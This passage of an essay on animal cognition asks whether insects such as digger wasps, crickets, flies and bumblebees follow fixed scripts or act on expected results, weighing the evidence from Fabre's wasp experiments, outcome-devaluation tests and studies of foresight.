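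Endotaxis is the strongest case for goal pursuit, because the animal reaches the same place from many starting points and a cell inside it signals how close that place is. But the signal is for the place where the animal found water, and the water may be gone. In the basic model, the goal cell's synapses can only strengthen, so the signal would keep leading the animal to a dried-up pool. The added forgetting rule would weaken those synapses when the signal predicted more water than the animal found.

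## Do insects follow scripts or act on expected results?

To feed her young, a digger wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes down alone, comes back up and then pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was underground. She brought it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

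The visit looks like a check that the burrow is safe. If the wasp knew why she was checking, we might expect her to remember that she had just checked. Forty visits suggest that she is following a script, in which bringing the cricket to the entrance triggers the next step whether or not that step is useful.

### Forty repeats or three

Fabre himself found wasps that broke the routine. In another colony of the same species, they dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. He tried a further colony the next day, and its wasps fell for the trick every time. He treated the flexible wasps as exceptions but gave no reason for doing so. Keijzer traces what other researchers found when they repeated the test, some of them with grasshoppers or caterpillars:

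| Researcher | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, and the others he tested were just as persistent |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | Wasps broke the routine, some sooner than others |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | She broke the routine on each of three days, after about four to seven repeats |
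| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before a wasp broke the routine |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She put each wasp's prey in 15 positions up to 8 cm from the entrance, in random order. When she retested 14 of the wasps, four kept repeating the loop and five broke out of it.

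Repeating the visit may also be sensible when something has moved the cricket. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the burrow and came out head first, ready to grab the caterpillar, so they had to learn a new way of turning to skip the visit. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck in the tunnel. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes up.

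The number of repeats is therefore a poor test of whether a wasp is following a script or acting on expected results. A wasp could go down again because she expected a second look to be useful, and a wasp following a script could stop because her response to the same trigger had weakened.

Teschner saw a more inventive solution on a sandy slope. A wasp brought her caterpillar up to the burrow six times, and each time failed to grab it quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. This was a new way to reach the same result, but Teschner saw it only once, and the wasp may have found it by chance.

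Baerends found better evidence that some visits are inspections. The wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before restocking it. Baerends replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on one visit affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. She must have remembered something about the nest, but the memory could be a simple setting for how many caterpillars to bring, with no representation of a well-fed larva.

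### How the exceptions disappeared

*The Science of Life*, a popular biology book of 1931, described Fabre's forty repeats and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Keijzer identifies the book as the likely source for Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who retold the story in 1963. Wooldridge left out Fabre's name and the Peckhams' result, and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer.

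Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version in 1973 as an example of a mechanical explanation that needed no beliefs or desires. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine, which he contrasted with human consciousness. Dennett later used the word to describe a worry about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because it suited opposing views of the mind. Fabre, who rejected evolution, could use it to separate insect instinct from human reason, while Wooldridge could use it to argue that human intelligence is mechanical too. Keijzer also suspects that people stop seeing an animal as an agent once an experimenter seems to control it completely.

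Dennett's philosophical point holds even if only some wasps repeat the visit mechanically, because those wasps would show that a simple routine can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. But the record undermines the broader claim that insects in general are this rigid.

### Wanting by degrees

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, and include Fabre's second colony. They treat wanting as a matter of degree. A thermostat is near the bottom of their scale because it cannot learn from failure. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely. A wasp that breaks her routine ranks higher because she behaves as though she has learned that a policy that just failed will probably fail again.

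They admit that she might instead be following a higher-level rule about when to skip a step. They also speculate that a beaver can treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and can look for different twigs if the first ones break. They think evolution favours such abilities because a general strategy overcomes more obstacles than a fixed list of steps. Similarly, a driver can plan a new route after learning the street map, but not after memorising only a series of turns.

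This scale captures real differences in flexibility, but it combines learning, prediction and planning, and an animal might have one without the others. Breaking a routine after three failures is at most evidence of learning.

We could also look for the planning outside the wasp. A machine could behave like an agent without working anything out if it looked up its responses in a table that listed a good one for every possible situation, but someone would have had to find those responses. Natural selection may have done the same job for the wasp by testing many versions of the routine on her ancestors. On this view, the wasp is part of a larger agent that includes evolution. This agent searched over generations, using the burrows and crickets of the past as its model of the world.

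The proposal explains how a routine can suit its purpose even when the animal doesn't know that purpose. It also implies that inherited routines should work best in situations the animal's ancestors often met. But if any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search, then a snail's shell is also the product of an agent. And the larger agent's goal would be survival or reproduction, not getting this cricket into this burrow.

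Yudkowsky and Soares warn against mixing such levels. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue wanted fame and promotion, but the machine searched for chess moves, not for ways to make its engineers famous. Similarly, we can learn about the function of the wasp's routine from evolution's search, but we still have to find out whether the wasp herself expects anything.

### A test of expected results

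Psychologists have a stricter test for goal-directed behaviour, which they developed mainly with rats. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, define behaviour as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to the link between an action and its outcome and to the outcome's current value. A rat's lever pressing is therefore goal-directed only if the rat has learned that pressing produces food and presses because it wants that food now.

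**Contingency degradation** tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on the link between its action and the outcome. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds when it presses a lever and in none of the others. The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets in 10% of the seconds when the rat does not press. The pellets taste as good as before and follow a press just as often, but pressing no longer makes them more likely. Rats press less after this change, as they should if they have learned what pressing achieves.

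**Outcome devaluation** tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. In the standard design, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings pellets and pulling a chain brings sugar solution. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of pellets away from the lever, then lets it choose between the lever and the chain, with neither delivering a reward. A goal-directed rat presses the lever less, even though pressing has never brought it a pellet it did not want.

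Withholding the rewards matters because a rat that pressed out of habit could otherwise taste the unwanted pellet and learn to stop. Having two actions matters because a full rat might press less only because it is less active. If it avoids the lever but still performs the other action, lower activity cannot explain the change.

The test works because a rat can learn to press the lever in two ways. Each reward might strengthen the link between seeing the lever and pressing it, much as reward changes synapses in the mushroom body. This is like storing a score of 5 for the lever and 5 for the chain. Eating pellets elsewhere changes neither score, so the rat should still choose the two equally often. Alternatively, the rat might store what each action produces and work out that outcome's value when it has to choose. If pellets are now worth 1 and sugar solution is still worth 5, the rat should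 choose the chain.

*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* describes a version of the test with two levers. Its researchers gave rats free access to one of the rewards for an hour, followed by a ten-minute choice without rewards. They then calculated

devaluation index = (*V* − *D*)/(*V* + *D*),

where *V* is the number of presses on the lever for the reward that kept its value, and *D* the number on the other lever. A rat that pressed 60 times on the first and 20 on the second would score 0.5, and one that pressed each 40 times would score zero.

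Rats and mice usually pass the devaluation test after moderate training but fail it after extensive training, according to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*. By then, their behaviour has become a **habit**, meaning it continues after its outcome has lost its value. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) warn from work on humans that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter has not reduced the outcome's value enough.

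### Crickets that stop wanting water

Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues ran a devaluation test on the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* (*Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, 2019). The crickets went without water for three days. An experimenter then held scented paper near each cricket's antennae for three seconds and touched a drop of water to its mouth. After four such pairings, the crickets spent more time exploring a source of that odour than a source of another odour.

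The next day, some crickets drank as much water as they wanted before the test, and these crickets no longer showed a significant preference for the odour. Control experiments indicated that drinking had not made them unable or unwilling to explore odours in general.

Crickets that had received four pairings a day for three days behaved differently. They still preferred the odour after drinking their fill. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets*, reports that the number of pairings was not enough to explain this:

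| Training | Total pairings | Response after drinking to satiety |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pairings on one day | 4 | No significant preference |
| 12 pairings on one day | 12 | At least partly reduced |
| 6 pairings a day for two days | 12 | At least partly reduced |
| 4 pairings a day for three days | 12 | Normal preference |

Similarly, a drug that blocks octopamine, the likely reward signal, abolished the preference after four pairings but had no effect after the three-day training.

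Mizunami and colleagues explain both results with a model that has two pathways. One runs directly from cells that respond to the odour to cells that produce the response, and the other runs through octopamine cells, which are not activated when the cricket has drunk its fill. To use invented numbers, suppose the response cells need a total input of 1. After short training, each pathway supplies 0.6, so the cricket responds only when it is thirsty. Extended training might raise the direct input to 1.1, which is enough without octopamine. The model is only conceptual, and nobody had tested it by recording from the cells.

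The model shows that a cricket could pass the test without its brain representing the water to come. Thirst could simply enable responses to this odour, so the cricket would stop responding when it had drunk enough.

The training method also limits what the result shows. It was **Pavlovian**, meaning that the odour and the water arrived together whatever the cricket did. The cricket walked to the odour in the test, but walking there had never brought it water, so it could not have learned to expect that result. The experiment therefore shows that a learned response can depend on the current value of a reward, but it cannot show that the cricket chose an action for its result.

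An experiment with rats shows that these are separate questions. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, rats learned that a lever signalled food. After extended training, devaluing the food did not change the behaviour of rats that mainly approached the lever, but other rats responded less.

Cricket habits also differ from those of rats. A rat's habit is usually tied to the place where it formed. Crickets trained briefly in the light responded less in the dark, while those trained for longer responded equally in light and dark. "Habit" may therefore refer to different processes in the two animals.

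Other insects also respond to changes in a reward's value. Mizunami describes experiments in which fruit flies responded less to an odour linked with sugar or water after consuming their fill of that reward. Researchers reduced the value of sugar for honeybees by pairing it with bitter quinine, and the bees then responded less to an odour that had predicted sugar. The bee result is harder to explain by a gate that depends on hunger, because making sugar unpleasant need not make a bee less hungry. But the fly and bee experiments were also Pavlovian.

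### Habits in flying flies

Flies can learn about the effects of their own actions. In *Mushroom Bodies Regulate Habit Formation in Drosophila*, Brembs (2009) held flies in place while they flew. When a fly tried to turn one way, a beam heated it and the light changed to one colour, such as blue. When it tried to turn the other way, the heat went off and the light changed to green. The flies could avoid the heat by learning which colour came with it, which turning direction caused it, or both.

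Brembs then turned off the heat and tested what the flies had learned. After eight minutes of training, flies had no preference for either turn if he removed the colours, but following a brief reminder they could still avoid the dangerous colour when a new flight movement controlled it. After 16 minutes, flies kept turning in the previously safe direction without the colours, but they failed to avoid the dangerous colour when the new movement controlled it.

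He concluded that longer training had turned a flexible behaviour into a habit. Flies with most of their mushroom-body output blocked behaved after eight minutes of training as normal flies did after 16, so the mushroom bodies seem to delay the habit. *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning* reports that flies with a mutation in the gene *FoxP* have trouble forming the habit.

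Here "habit" means that an old movement interferes with a new task. Brembs did not change the value of the outcome. Heat was as unpleasant after training as before, so a fly might also have kept turning to the safe side because it still expected heat on the other. His statistical tests compared each group's score with zero instead of comparing the two training times with each other, which somewhat weakens the evidence for a change.

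An experimenter could combine this task with devaluation. The experimenter could first train flies to avoid heat by turning, then cool them until they would welcome warmth. If the flies stopped avoiding the hot side before feeling the heat again, that would be evidence that they had learned what each turn produced.

Fly larvae can learn from the effects of their actions. They learn to bend to one side when doing so activates certain neurons that signal reward, according to *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae*. But this reward is artificial, so the larvae never receive a food, which an experimenter could more easily make less attractive.

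### Predicting where things will be

Acting on expected results also requires some ability to predict. Perry and Chittka (2019), in *How foresight might support the behavioral flexibility of arthropods*, argue that many insects have a basic form of foresight. They trace it to the need of every moving animal with good eyes to distinguish the changes in its view that it causes itself from those with outside causes. If a fly turns 30° to the left, its view should shift 30° to the right. If the view shifts 40° instead, something outside the fly must have caused the other 10°. The brain can separate the two by using a copy of its movement command, called an **efference copy**, to predict the shift that the turn will cause.

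There is good evidence that flies act on expected results. Some of the neurons that respond to a moving scene stop firing while the fly makes a voluntary turn. Locusts also act on information from a moment earlier. When researchers removed a rung from a small ladder after a locust had begun its step, the locust reached for where the rung had been before correcting itself.

A dragonfly hunting another insect turns its head at almost the same moment as its body manoeuvres, which keeps the prey in the sharpest part of its vision. Perry and Chittka take this as a sign that the dragonfly predicts both the prey's path and the effects of its own flight, rather than only reacting to the prey's movements. Without prediction, it would aim at the last place it saw the prey. If the prey crossed its view at 1 m per second and the dragonfly took 50 milliseconds to react, it would miss by 5 cm.

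On a simpler account, the dragonfly predicts only the next fraction of a second. Its brain could combine the prey's current speed with its own movement command to keep the prey's image in place, without comparing several possible flights or representing catching and eating the prey. Planning can include such predictions, but an animal can make them without planning.

Perry and Chittka argue more broadly that a separate routine for every situation would require too many routines. Orb-web spiders that have lost one or two legs, for example, build slightly different webs that catch prey just as well. Perry and Chittka favour the explanation that the spider has an expectation of the finished web and adjusts its movements to achieve it, rather than having one program for eight legs, another for seven and so on.

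Behaviour could also come from a local rule, which can produce different movements in different bodies, as it did in Der and Martius's robots. A spider that placed each thread by feeling for the last one might adapt to a missing leg without a mental picture of the whole web. Perry and Chittka also cite the detours of *Portia* spiders as evidence of planning, but in the experiments Okasha reports, a simple visual rule explains the spiders' choice of direction.

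The example from ants also has a simple explanation. *Aphaenogaster* ants drop debris into liquid food and carry the soaked pieces home. When researchers offered them unfamiliar materials, they came to prefer paper and sponge, which absorb the most, and they cut the sponge into smaller pieces. Because the preference developed over several trials, the ants could have learned from how much food each material brought them, without foreseeing which would work best.

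### Bumblebees that move balls

In a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues, which Perry and Chittka describe, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar. The demonstrator always moved the furthest of three balls because the other two were glued down. When the observers were later alone with three loose balls, they chose the closest, even when it was black and the demonstrator's ball had been yellow.

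The observers did not copy the demonstrator's exact movements, and they had never rolled a ball themselves. Perry and Chittka conclude that the observers recognised the aim of getting a ball to the centre and picked the most efficient way to achieve it.

A bee could make the same choice with less foresight. It had seen reward arrive when a ball was at the centre, so it might be most attracted to the ball that looked most like that scene. Perry and Chittka reply to a related objection, that the bees just landed near the centre and moved the nearest ball. They note that the observer bees surveyed the balls first and then flew straight to the one closest to the centre. That makes an accident unlikely, but a bee attracted to that ball would also fly straight to it. Attraction would not explain why the bee then rolled the ball the right way, but it may have learned this from the demonstration.

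In an experiment published in June 2026, Loukola and a different team tested bees without a demonstration. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees first learned that a blue artificial flower contained a reward and that a ball was movable and harmless. The researchers then put the flower out of reach on the ceiling of a low arena. To get to it, the bees had to roll the ball under the flower and climb onto the ball, which nobody had trained them to do. Mind Matters quotes a report in *Scientific American* that 16 of 22 bees succeeded.

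The researchers based the task on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments of a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. In harder versions, the bees could not see the flower while they moved the ball but still got it to the right place, so they were not simply steering towards a visible target. The researchers say their controls also exclude accidents, play and trial and error, but they do not claim that bees think like humans.

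Bumblebees roll balls in play without any reward, so a bee that rolls a ball for long enough may pass under the flower by chance. The researchers answer that successful bees moved in a more directed way. But even if bees rolled the balls at random, those that happened to take a direct path would be more likely to succeed, so that comparison alone could mislead us. The hidden-flower tests are better evidence, provided that the bees reached the right place more often than they would have by rolling at random.

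The arena was too low for the bees to drink while flying, but a few hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The study's lead author told Scientific American that the paper did not report these cases and that the bees could not be counted as successes. Yet if they were pursuing sugar, they may have understood the task as well as the others did. We would expect a goal-directed animal to use different means to reach the same food, although hanging might also be how bees ordinarily reach awkward flowers.

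None of the controls in the university's account changed the value of the reward. An experimenter could do this by letting bees taste bitter quinine in the blue flower, somewhere with no ball, and then returning them to the arena with the flower on the ceiling. If bees roll the ball because of what they expect to drink, they should lose interest before they reach the flower, but if they roll it because they enjoy rolling, they should keep doing so.
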